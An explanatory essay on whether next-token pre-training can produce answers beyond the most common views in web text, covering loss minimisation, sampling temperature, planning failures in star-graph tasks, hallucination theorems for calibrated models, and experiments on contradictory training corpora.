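# Can next-token pre-training go beyond the most common views in web text?

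## The argument that prediction favours the majority

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each way a text might continue. Claude Shannon proposed the idea in the 1940s, and for decades engineers used small language models in speech recognition and machine translation systems, as Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) recount in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. The models behind today's chatbots use the same idea, but their developers train them on trillions of words, mostly from the web.

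Web text isn't checked for accuracy, and a mistaken claim is sometimes more common than the correct one. A language model trained mainly to predict this text might therefore only be able to repeat what people wrote most often. Several researchers hold some form of this view. Others, including people who built the models, think it badly underrates what accurate prediction requires. The disagreement depends on details of how training works, so those come first.

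### Training and sampling

Next-token pre-training is the first and largest stage of training a language model. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a web page might contain the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra." (Canberra may take up two or three tokens, but this example treats it as one.) Given the tokens "The capital of Australia is", the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that Canberra becomes a little more probable after those words. It does the same at every other position in the sentence, and in every other document. *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors* (McGoldrick, 2026) describes the procedure as a loop around one operation, which makes the token that came next more likely, given the tokens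 before it.

The number that pre-training drives down is the cross-entropy loss. In words, it is the average, over all the tokens in the training text, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. In symbols:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

Here $w_t$ is the token at position $t$, $w_{<t}$ is everything before it, $N$ is the number of tokens and $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters. With natural logarithms, a model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum. At 0.5 it adds 0.7, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6, so the loss heavily penalises a model that gives the actual next token a very low probability. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) calls this task distribution estimation, in which an ideal model would reproduce the probabilities of whatever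 process generated the text.

The formula has no term for whether a statement is true. OpenAI notes in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) that pre-training text has no "true/false" labels, and the model learns only from examples of fluent language. If another page reads "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the same procedure slightly raises the probability of "Sydney".

A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model. Given a question, it continues the text as some document might, either with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam sheet. Later training is called post-training. Developers train the model to imitate answers that people have chosen, or they adjust it with rewards. In one important kind of post-training, the model attempts problems and the training program reinforces the attempts that an automatic check finds correct. McGoldrick points out that a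 token then becomes more likely because it belonged to a successful attempt, not because anyone had written it before. Chatbots have been through post-training, so their good answers are weak evidence about what pre-training alone achieved.

A sampling program turns the model's probabilities into text by picking a token, appending it and repeating. Suppose that 60% of the sentences in a corpus that begin "The capital of Australia is" end in Sydney and 40% end in Canberra, and that a base model has learned exactly those shares. The program raises each probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature setting, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At a temperature of 1, the output is Sydney 60% of the time. At 0.5 it is Sydney 69% of the time, and at 0.2, 88%. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, gives Sydney every time. In that case the sampling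 rule, rather than training, turns a 60% majority in the text into 100% of the output.

Always choosing the most likely answer can be sensible. Wagner and Abend use the example of a biased coin that lands heads more often than tails. Guessing "heads" on every toss is the policy with the highest hit rate, but it doesn't tell you the coin's actual probability of landing heads. A base model that has matched its training text predicts "heads" at the rate people *write* it, which is higher than the rate at which coins land heads.

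### The premises

With those pieces in place, the argument goes like this:

1. Pre-training lowers the loss, and the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the text.
2. Web text mixes contradictory claims, and the popularity of a claim is not its truth.
3. Nothing in the loss gives credit for understanding, or for being right about the world.
4. So the model will favour the common answer, and what looks like competence is recall of stored text and blending of similar examples.

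Two business-school scholars, Felin and Holweg (2024), give the most direct published version of this argument in *Theory Is All You Need*. They imagine a language model trained in 1633, the year of Galileo's trial, on everything written up to then. They say its answers would contradict Galileo's view that the Earth goes round the Sun, because Aristotle, Ptolemy and the textbooks that followed them would dominate the corpus. Including Copernicus would not help, they argue, because he would be heavily outnumbered. They add that the model would be more likely to produce text supporting astrology than Galileo's view, because the astronomer Tycho Brahe and many others had vouched for astrology. The Vatican Observatory reproduces this passage in *Galileo Condemned by AI*.

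Felin and Holweg also explain why language models appear competent. They describe a model as a generalised translator, which turns one way of saying something into another way of saying the same thing, producing new sentences without new content. They grant that models' success on difficult exams is remarkable, but attribute it to a superhuman capacity for memorising.

The thought experiment depends on greedy decoding more than Felin and Holweg suggest. Suppose 95% of the relevant text in 1633 was geocentric. A model that matched those shares, sampled at temperature 1, would take Galileo's side about one time in twenty. Felin and Holweg describe the output as a probabilistic draw, but their conclusion that the model would "only" restate the consensus also requires a lower temperature. (They discuss greedy choice and temperature in a footnote.) The thought experiment also assumes that prediction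 cannot make use of the evidence in the corpus, which is the question at issue. The corpus of 1633 included tables of planetary positions and Galileo's own reports of the phases of Venus, which do not fit Ptolemy's system, though they do fit Brahe's.

Popularity is a poor guide to truth. Web text can also misrepresent how common things are, even when each sentence is accurate, because people write about what seems worth mentioning. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom bother to say that a ripe one is yellow.

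A majority in the text is also not the same as a majority of people. Bender and colleagues trace training data back to the people who produced it. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of Reddit's US users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. For its successor, GPT-3, OpenAI filtered a much larger crawl of the web to keep the documents most similar to those pages. It also added Wikipedia, where surveys put the share of women and girls among editors between 8.8% and 15%. Another widely used dataset excluded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them to do with sex, which removed text by gay and transgender writers as well as pornography. Bender and colleagues argue that each step gives dominant views more weight. They expect models to reproduce this imbalance and even amplify it, and to retain older attitudes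 after society has changed. Their examples are about social attitudes, where it often makes little sense to speak of a correct answer, so the evidence supports the claim about what a corpus over-represents much better than any claim about arithmetic or geography.

### Form without meaning, imitation without ground truth

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) make the most fundamental argument for the third premise. They distinguish form, which is anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, from meaning, which is a relation between form and something outside language. They write this relation as a set of pairs $(e, i)$, where $e$ is an expression and $i$ is a communicative intent that a speaker can use $e$ to evoke. A language model's training data contains the expressions but not the intents. They conclude that the relation cannot, in principle,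 be learned from such data, however much of it there is.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) illustrates this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the undersea cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and it eventually learns to predict B's replies accurately. It then cuts the cable and poses as B. It can keep up small talk with A. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it answers "Cool idea, great job!", because B often replied that way to similarly worded messages. When A is running from a bear and asks how to build a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help.

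The catapult reply illustrates the majority argument, because the octopus gives the usual response to similar text when it doesn't understand the message. But the conclusion about meaning could be true without the conclusion about majorities, and vice versa. Bender and Koller warn against confusing what a speaker intends with what is true, since speakers can be mistaken or lying. A system could therefore understand what every writer on the web intended and still repeat their errors. Another system might pick out correct answers by their statistical fit with other text, without understanding what any writer intended.

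Bender and Koller give the example of a model that trains on all the Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub and then has to give a program's output. They argue that it must fail, because programs alone do not show what running them does. Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, short checks that specify what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could get partial grounding from these tests, provided its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. The web is full of comparable material, such as worked sums, records of chess games and weather logs. If a model can learn to use this material without being specially equipped to, their claim that it cannot learn meaning from text alone, even in principle, is much weaker.

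A year later, Bender and colleagues summed up the position by calling a language model a "stochastic parrot", a system "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms it has observed", guided by how those forms combine but not by what they mean.

Richard Sutton reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He is a founder of reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn from rewards by trial and error, and won the 2024 Turing Award. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models are about "mimicking people". People have models of the world, but in his view a program that copies what they say has only a model of people. Language models "have the ability to predict what a person would say", he said, but not what will happen. A system that acts and then observes the result can find out it was wrong, but a language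 model in conversation gets no such correction. Sutton therefore thinks there is no ground truth in this setup and "no right thing to say".

Patel objected that next-token prediction is precisely prediction followed by correction. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model itself should say, not something the world does in response. That seems right for a chatbot in use, but less clearly right for pre-training. There, the actual next token is a fact that the model did not choose, and in a weather log or a laboratory report it records what happened.

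Sutton said that nothing in gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters, makes the model generalise well. It finds some solution to the problems in the training data. But in his view, if the only way to solve those problems is a rule that solves all problems of that kind, training will find that rule. He declines to call this generalisation, but it is one way prediction could produce more than the most common answer.

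### The detective novel

The best-known reply comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time. Thompson's transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023) records an example he gave to Jensen Huang of the chip company NVIDIA in March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. On the last page of a detective novel with a complicated plot, the detective gathers everyone together and is about to name the criminal. The task is to predict the name. Knowing which names are common in novels helps little, because predicting well requires following the clues. Sutskever argued that better predictions reflect better understanding.

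Sutskever's general claim is that text is "a projection of the world", and that a network which compresses text well enough must learn "some representation of the process that produced the text". For example, he said that a model trained only on text will still place red closer to orange than to blue, because facts about vision leak into what people write. They leak slowly, he said, but there is a great deal of text. This directly answers the octopus argument, because it means that text carries traces of the missing half of the pairs. He made the claim more strongly to Patel in *Ilya Sutskever*, saying that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to its creation.

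One reply is that understanding could be the most efficient way to lower the loss, even though the loss doesn't measure it directly. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but an incentive towards understanding doesn't show that training produces it. The incentive may also be weak. In a novel of 100,000 tokens with eight suspects, going from a blind guess to near-certainty about the culprit lowers the loss by about 2.1 nats on a single token, or 0.00002 nats per token averaged over the book. Only experiments can settle whether training finds improvements that small or instead leads the model to memorise the endings of famous novels.

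In Sutskever's detective novel example, the word to predict is the true answer because the author made it so. But on a web page whose writer thinks the capital of Australia is Sydney, the word to predict is "Sydney", and a model that perfectly understood what produced the page would predict that error. In Thompson's transcript, Sutskever says that pre-training teaches a model to predict how a random piece of internet text would continue, and that making a truthful assistant takes additional training. He described this later training as communicating to the model what its developers want it to be, rather than teaching it new knowledge. On his account, a base model may be able to tell that Canberra is the capital and still write "Sydney".

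Sutskever has since become less satisfied with the results. In November 2025 he called the generalisation of language models "inadequate", according to the forum post *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), though he suggested the causes were reinforcement learning and poor choice of data.

### Four ways to go beyond frequency

Much of the disagreement persists because "going beyond the most common view" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

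1. *Giving a minority answer when the context calls for it.* Say Sydney leads 60 to 40 overall, but Canberra leads in official gazettes. A model that writes Canberra when the text so far looks like a gazette has departed from the overall count. It may still be matching frequencies, only narrower ones.
2. *Preferring the correct answer when it is no more common than the false one.* Here the context is no help, because the same sorts of page have Sydney at least as often as Canberra. To prefer Canberra, the model has to use something besides the tally, such as agreement with other sentences about where Parliament sits.
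3. *Doing better than every individual source.* Imagine a hundred writers who each know 80 of 100 capitals, with their gaps in different places. A model that learned from all of them might get every capital right. Simple vote-counting can do this, so it is no proof of understanding, but it does refute the idea that an imitator can be no better than the people it imitates.
4. *Reaching a correct answer that the text does not contain.* No page states the answer in any wording, and the model has to work it out from what the pages do state.

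Galileo's case tests whether a model can prefer a correct answer that is rarer than its rival, since Copernicus had published in 1543. Newton's law of gravitation, published in 1687, would test whether a model trained on the corpus of 1633 can produce an answer that the corpus does not contain. Felin and Holweg say a model can do neither, except by a random fluke. The over-representation that Bender and colleagues document would remain a problem even if a model could produce minority views given suitable context, because most users supply no such context. Sutskever rejected the idea that imitation stops at human level. He told Patel that a good enough base model, asked what a person of great insight and ability would do, might extrapolate from data about ordinary people to a person who does not exist.

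## What minimising the prediction loss implies

The majority argument starts from the correct premise that cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. A short calculation proves this and shows that the relevant frequency is how often each token comes next given all the preceding text, which can differ greatly from how often it appears overall.

### Matching the text, given the context

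Take one context, $c$, meaning all the tokens before some position, and suppose it occurs many times in the training text. Let $p(w)$ be the share of those occurrences in which token $w$ came next, and let $q(w)$ be the probability the model gives to $w$. The average loss at this context splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_w p(w)\log q(w) = -\sum_w p(w)\log p(w) + \sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the text at this point. It measures how varied the continuations are, and no change to the model affects it. The second sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model is from the text. It is never negative, because $\log x \le x-1$ for every positive $x$, and so

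$$\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{q(w)}{p(w)} \le \sum_w p(w)\left(\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}-1\right) \le 0$$

The last step holds because the model's probabilities can't sum to more than one. The divergence is zero only when $q(w)=p(w)$ for every token. The full loss is an average over contexts, so a model flexible enough to treat each context separately minimises it by matching the token frequencies in each one.

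In the earlier example, 60% of sentences give Sydney as the capital of Australia and 40% give Canberra. A model that reproduces those shares has an average loss of 0.67 on that token. If it rounds the majority up to 99%, its loss rises to 1.85. If it gives 99% to Canberra, the correct answer, its loss is 2.77. Pre-training therefore pushes a model away from always backing the majority, and even harder away from always backing the truth. (A low temperature brings the majority back afterwards, when the sampling program picks tokens.)

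Nothing in the derivation mentions the overall share of an answer. To see what the context does, sort the pages into kinds of source, $s$, such as quiz forums or government gazettes. The share of each continuation is then a mixture:

$$p(w\mid c)=\sum_s p(s\mid c)\,p(w\mid s,c)$$

A model that minimises the prediction loss must output a weighted sum over kinds of source. Each term is $p(w\mid s,c)$, the probability that a source of kind $s$ continues the text so far, $c$, with the token $w$, weighted by the probability of that kind of source given $c$. This holds whether or not anything inside the model corresponds to a list of sources.

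Suppose 1,000 pages answer the same question, and most are popular while a few are specialist. The two kinds differ in which answer they give, A or B, and in how often they include a cue, such as a list of references at the top.

| Kind of page | Pages | Answer A | Answer B | Carry the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 900 | 630 | 270 | 45 |
| Specialist | 100 | 10 | 90 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 640 | 360 | 125 |

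Across all pages, A has 64% and B has 36%. Of the 125 pages with the cue, 80 are specialist, so a page with the cue is specialist with probability 0.64. B's share is 90% on specialist pages and 30% on the others. If the cue is related to the answer only through the type of page, the probability of B on a page with the cue is 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.3, or about 68%, up from 36% overall. A second, independent cue of the same strength would raise the probability that the page is specialist to 97% and the probability of B to 88%. More cues of this kind cannot raise B above 90%, its share on specialist pages.

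This answers the simplest version of the majority argument. If a base model trained on Felin and Holweg's corpus of 1633 is given a text that opens like one of Galileo's letters, it should continue the text as Galileo would, because the opening makes him a likely author.

The effect is limited, since A still leads B by 64% to 36% when there is no cue either way. If a page could have shown the cue but doesn't, it is slightly more likely to be a popular page, and A's probability rises to 69%. A casually worded question is also a cue, and it favours the popular pages. The specialist cue made B more probable because specialists write B, not because B is true. If the hundred specialist pages were astrological almanacs that shared an error, a cue typical of almanacs would make that error more probable by the same calculation.

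### Contexts that have never occurred

The calculation assumed that the context occurs many times in the training text, but long contexts rarely do. Even if only ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 made sense at each position, there would be 10²⁰ sensible sequences of 20 tokens, while a corpus of ten trillion tokens contains at most about 10¹³ sequences of that length. So nearly every context of a paragraph or more is new, and the training text contains no next-token frequencies for the model to match.

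For a context that occurred exactly once, the count is misleading because the token that came next has a share of 100%. A model could therefore reach the minimum loss on its training text by memorising every document, but this would not help it predict a new one. Developers want a low loss on new text from the same sources. For that, $p$ has to mean the probability with which writers would continue a context, and nobody can find this by counting.

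Older language models did rely on counts. Trigram models, which dominated in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from how often it had followed the two words before it. OpenAI gives the example of completing "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence beginning "He" with "his mind". A trigram model uses only "out of" to predict the next word, so it can't distinguish the two sentences and must get at least half of such completions wrong. A longer window would fix this, but the text needed to fill the counts grows exponentially with the window's length.

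A neural network avoids the problem by using the same parameters for every context, so a correction made on one sentence changes its predictions for many others. Which others depends on its inductive bias, the preferences built into its design and training procedure. If a corpus consists of worked sums, a network that stored each sum in a table could have the same training loss as one that had learned to add and carry. The loss would then give no reason to prefer either, even though they could answer every new sum differently.

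How much this weakens the majority argument depends on the question. The argument is strongest for questions like "What is the capital of Australia?", which people have asked in thousands of wordings that a model can easily treat as one context, so a tally of the answers is informative. For a question about a particular bug in a particular program, "the most common answer" isn't defined until someone decides which past texts count as the same question, and deciding this well already takes some generalisation.

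### Compression and simple rules

One influential account of these built-in preferences starts from compression. If a model gives a token probability $p$, a suitable code can store that token in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1.3 bits when $p$ is 0.4 and 6.6 bits when $p$ is 0.01. The total over a corpus is the prediction loss in different units, so a better predictor compresses text into a smaller file. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) cites Delétang and colleagues (2024) for the finding that language models are strong general-purpose compressors.

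The principle of minimum description length connects prediction loss to truth. Under this principle, the best model $M$ minimises $L(M)+L(D\mid M)$, the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe the data given the model. Suppose a corpus contains every sum twice, once solved correctly and once with a random slip. One short rule covers all the correct answers, but each slip must be described separately. A learner that favours short descriptions can therefore apply the rule to get a new sum right, but has no rule that would produce a particular wrong answer.

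However, the prediction loss contains only the second part of that total. It doesn't penalise the model's complexity, so a preference for short descriptions has to come from somewhere else, such as the network's design or the way training adjusts it. Krestnikov offers some support for such a preference, citing Goldblum and colleagues (2024), among others, for the claim that neural networks prefer simple functions.

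A simple rule can be false: a pupil who always forgets to carry follows a rule about as short as correct addition. Krestnikov's compression account therefore predicts that training won't filter out a coherent error, meaning one produced by a single consistent rule. "The capital is the largest city" is a very short rule that works for France and Japan but wrongly gives Sydney for Australia. Still, a true theory sometimes compresses data better than a false one. Kepler's planetary tables of 1627 were much more accurate than the older ones, so a compressor with enough observations to store would gain by adopting his astronomy, but one working mainly on textbooks by Ptolemy's followers would gain very little. Krestnikov tested the compression account in training experiments but now keeps it only as a motivation, because the experiments failed to isolate compression as the mechanism.

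### Is predicting a writer harder than being one?

Compression does not determine how capable the best predictor would have to be. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) thinks it would have to be more capable than the people who wrote the text. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he imagines someone in a box who has to predict the next word of everything on the internet, and asks whether being as smart as the smartest person who wrote any of it would be enough.

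His simplest example is a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Anyone can write the line "8633, 89, 97" by picking two primes and multiplying them. A model reads the product first, so it has to factor 8633 to predict the rest. Similarly, the results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, and predicting it may take more insight than anyone had before the experiment.

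Yudkowsky makes a similar point about mistakes. People make them without effort, but predicting which mistake someone will make requires a detailed model of that person. He compares the predictor to an actress who knows you well enough to play your errors but needn't be as error-prone as you are. People also spend hours revising some texts, while a model has a fixed number of steps to predict each token. He concludes that predicting text is "harder than being an actual human", and calls this a "naked mathematical truth".

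This refutes the inference that predicting human text never requires more than human ability. It shows much less about any actual model. Commenters on the essay objected that the minimum of a loss is a poor guide to the loss a given system will reach, which depends on its design and computing power. A defender agreed, but replied that the argument only requires that improvement beyond the human level would still reduce the loss. Another commenter pointed out that the same is true of nearly any task, including chess and calculating the digits of pi, and Yudkowsky confirmed that this was his intended reading. On that reading, the argument shows that human ability is not an upper limit for these models, but not that any model gets near that level. Similarly, humans cannot achieve a perfect score at chess, but you can't infer from this how well a particular program plays.

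Yudkowsky himself says that GPT will not factor products of large primes. A model that can't factor can still lower its loss by learning that the number after the product is a prime with about half as many digits, and by giving each such prime a probability that matches how often it appears. This is still frequency matching, but based only on the features of the text that the model can work out. So the same model might do real inference on one token and fall back on common answers at the next.

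The essay also doesn't claim that the actress will be accurate. She acts out the errors she expects, just as the base model predicts "Sydney" on a page whose author believes it.

### A planning task that next-token training misses

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, built a task that makes it easy to measure how far training falls short of minimising the loss. A perfect next-token predictor exists for this task, because every probability distribution over sequences can be written exactly as a series of next-token predictions. They tested whether training produces that predictor.

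The task uses a star-shaped graph with a central node and $d$ arms of equal length. The prompt lists the graph's edges in random order, then names the centre and the tip of one arm, and the model has to write out the path from the centre to that tip. An easy method is to start at the tip, where only one edge leads back towards the centre, follow the edges inwards, and write the path in reverse.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 examples for each shape of graph. Some were transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, and others used a different architecture called Mamba. One of the transformers was a pre-trained version of GPT-2. The researchers trained every model until it fitted the training examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models wrote the correct path about $1/d$ of the time, no better than picking an arm at random.

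This happens because, at each position in training, the model receives the *correct* path up to that point, a practice known as teacher forcing. To predict the third node, it needs only to find the second node in the list of edges and copy its neighbour. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues. Once the model has learned the shortcut, it can easily predict every node except the first one out from the centre, so the other nodes no longer help it learn to plan. Predicting that first node still requires the whole backward search, which the model has to discover from a single token that is either right or wrong. Under Bachmann and Nagarajan's assumptions, the time needed to learn this grows exponentially with the length of the arm.

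To test the explanation, the researchers started the models down a randomly chosen arm. In nearly all settings the models followed it to the end, whether or not it led to the goal. When the researchers reversed the target, so that the path began at the tip of the arm, even models trained from scratch learned the task. They also trained models to predict every node in the answer without seeing the earlier ones. Most of these models couldn't fit even the training examples, but on some of the easier graphs they learned the task and generalised.

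The loss on the training examples gave no warning of the failure, because the models had memorised the first steps they couldn't work out. And the random choice of arm is just what frequency matching gives a model that makes no use of the goal, since each arm is equally often the right one. (This isn't the familiar complaint that small errors accumulate. An error rate of 1% per token does give an 87% chance of at least one error in 200 tokens, but here the first choice is already a guess.)

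The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. In an *FAQ* about the paper, Nagarajan says it isn't a claim about what current chatbots can solve. He accepts that reinforcement learning, or letting a model write out intermediate steps, could overcome the failure. The severity of the failure also depends on the graphs having arms that never branch, which isn't how language works, and he expects models to learn the task if the training data mixes graphs of varying complexity. He is still concerned that next-token training may be inefficient, wasting information already in the data.

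In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) reproduced the failure on graphs with as few as nine nodes, then removed it with small changes to standard training. One change blanked out or replaced some of the earlier answer tokens so that the model could no longer rely on copying. This broke the search into shorter searches that the model could learn separately. The fix worked on small graphs but worked less well as they grew. Frydenlund concludes that the original claim against next-token prediction is unfounded, or at least extremely limited, and "limited" seems the better word given the trouble with larger graphs. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) find that training a model to predict several tokens ahead beats next-token training on path-finding and on some logic and number puzzles.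 For a simplified two-layer transformer, they prove that multi-token training leads the model to look at the end of the path first and trace the path backwards.

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most surprising follow-up, in which models learn the graph during training instead of reading it in the prompt. The models memorised the edges of one huge star, along with complete paths to some of its tips, and then found paths to tips whose full paths they had never seen. This version is closer to how a pre-trained model uses facts it has absorbed from the web. The models placed the nodes in an internal space where nearness reflected distance along the graph, including for pairs of nodes that never appeared together. If they had stored the edges as a lookup table, finding a path would have meant chaining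 many lookups, which should be very hard to learn without guidance at each step.

This arrangement is also hard to explain by simplicity, because the researchers found that models learn it even when it is no more succinct than a lookup table. In a smaller model they trace it to a bias that arises when training minimises the cross-entropy loss, but they don't have a full explanation for transformers. Their evidence comes from artificial graphs, and they describe results on similar reasoning in ordinary language as mixed.

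Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that fiction poses the same difficulty as their star graphs. An author may settle on a backstory before inventing the conflict that opens the book, while a model learns to predict the opening first. They conjecture that such a model would start arbitrary conflicts and then force a resolution, though they haven't tested this. The difficulty doesn't directly affect predicting the name in Sutskever's detective novel, because the clues come first, but planting those clues would be harder.

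### Why a calibrated model states falsehoods

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a model close to the minimum loss will still state falsehoods, even if its training corpus contains no errors. Here "calibrated" means that statements to which the model gives a certain probability occur in real text with that same probability, on average. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast.

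The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which don't follow from any rule, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. It relies on an estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If 20% of the draws in a large sample are items that appear in it exactly once, the chance that the next draw is an item not in the sample is also about 20%. Likewise, if a fifth of the statements in a corpus appear only once, about a fifth of future statements will be new, and a calibrated model must assign about that much probability to statements outside its corpus. The model can't distinguish true unseen statements from the far more numerous false ones, so roughly a fifth of what it generates will be false.

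OpenAI's paper, which has Kalai and Vempala among its authors, extends this to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". If each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from equally plausible ones, then with probability at least 99%:

$$\text{error rate}\ \ge\ \text{sr}-\frac{2}{|E|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

Here $\text{sr}$, the singleton rate, is the number of questions answered exactly once in training, divided by the $N$ training examples. $|E|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. With a billion training examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the two middle terms add up to about one percentage point, so a perfectly calibrated model gets at least 19% of birthdays wrong.

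OpenAI argues that pre-training makes a model calibrated because a miscalibrated model could easily lower its loss. Suppose the answers a model assigns high probability have a total probability of 70%, but those answers appear 60% of the time in real text. Scaling all those probabilities down together would lower the loss, so the model isn't at a minimum. Any model that can make this adjustment should therefore end up with a small $\delta$. This fits OpenAI's published results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the base model was well calibrated and calibration got worse after reinforcement learning.

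Kalai and Vempala's result that language models must hallucinate applies only to calibrated models. A program that answers from a database or a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates, but it predicts web text very poorly. The theorem also doesn't cover facts that follow from a rule, such as 572 being less than 120,523, where the training text can determine the answer without stating it. There is also no statistical reason for errors on facts that nearly always appear several times in the training text, such as the titles of published papers, so when models invent references, the cause must be something else, perhaps limited capacity.

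Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by training simple word-pair models on facts about films. As the share of one-off facts rose from 0 to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about zero to about 50%. They then repeated a small part of the training data, as little as 5%, to make models overconfident about it and therefore worse at matching the distribution of the text. This deliberate miscalibration cut false statements by up to 40%, and in fine-tuned transformers it helped significantly in six of eight settings.

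An invented birthday is a claim that nobody wrote down, so the theorem contradicts the strict claim that a predictor can only repeat its corpus. This hardly helps Sutskever, because almost none of the new statements are true under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions. They assume that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and that false ones vastly outnumber true ones. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that unseen statements in science aren't equally likely to be true, since known compounds make some untried formulas much more plausible than others.

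They add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data makes plausible but doesn't settle, each with a probability of being true between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Within the frontier, the expected ratio of true to false statements lies between $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ and $\beta/(1-\beta)$. The model produces one falsehood for each discovery if every candidate has an even chance of being true, and nine if the chance is one in ten. The share of one-off facts, which set the floor on errors, also limits discoveries. If that share is 20%, the chances are even and the model is well calibrated, at most about 10% of its statements can be new and true. In experiments on chemical formulas and DNA sequences, Uzunoglu and colleagues raised the share of one-off facts in the training data, and models recovered more targets from test sets newer than the models' knowledge.

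The bound assumes that a frontier exists, but a model may instead spread its probability over the far larger number of arbitrary falsehoods. Uzunoglu and colleagues represent this as the fraction of unseen probability that falls outside the frontier. As that fraction approaches one, the guaranteed rate of discovery falls to zero. The fraction depends on what the model has generalised from its training text, and calibration doesn't determine it.

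## Training on text that contradicts itself

If half the worked solutions to some kind of problem are correct, half are wrong, and the pages otherwise look alike, a model that minimises the prediction loss gives correct and wrong solutions a 50% probability each. Any bias towards the correct solutions must come from how training fits the model to the data. Researchers can test for such a bias by writing the corpus themselves, so that they know exactly how often each answer appears.

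Krestnikov trained transformers on contradictory solutions to mathematics problems. The main corpus contains 5,000 problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. One problem asks for a simpler form of 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which is 2x + 15. In one version of the corpus, the wrong solutions contain random slips, such as an answer of 2x + 11. In another, they follow a coherent false rule, such as multiplying only the first term inside a bracket, which turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5 and gives an answer of 2x + 5. Krestnikov trained models of 3.5 million to 86 million parameters from scratch on each version, and later ran related tests on models of up to 3.08 billion.

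### Counting every possible error

The obvious test is to count how often a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one wrong solution. Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models, trained on text containing random errors, do so on 87.4% of problems. A model with no preference for the truth could score even higher, so this result does not establish such a preference.

Suppose half the solutions to a problem in the training text are correct, and the other half each contain one of ten equally common slips. A model that matches these frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each slip 5%. The correct solution is then ten times as likely as any single slip, so the model favors the correct solution in every pairwise comparison. A coherent error has only one form, which gets the whole 50%, so the correct solution has no such advantage. The pairwise test would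 therefore show a large difference between random and coherent errors even for a model that only matched frequencies in both cases.

Krestnikov's remedy is to list every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have produced, and to calculate the correct solution's share of the total:

$$\text{share}=\frac{p(\text{correct})}{p(\text{correct})+\sum_{e\in E}p(e)}$$

Here $E$ is the set of possible errors. Frequency matching now scores exactly 50%, however many forms an error can take. On this measure, the correct solution gets 59.0% at 86 million parameters, averaged over four training runs. Counting only the one error in the corpus would have given 77.6%. The preference for the correct solution is nine points above chance, compared with 28 or 37 points on the two pairwise measures.

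Krestnikov found almost the same share, 59.4%, on a second corpus in which each problem has either a correct solution or a wrong one, but not both. The pairwise test can be misleading here. The smallest model trained on this corpus wins 76.3% of its comparisons, but the correct solution's share is 50.2%, so the model has no measurable preference.

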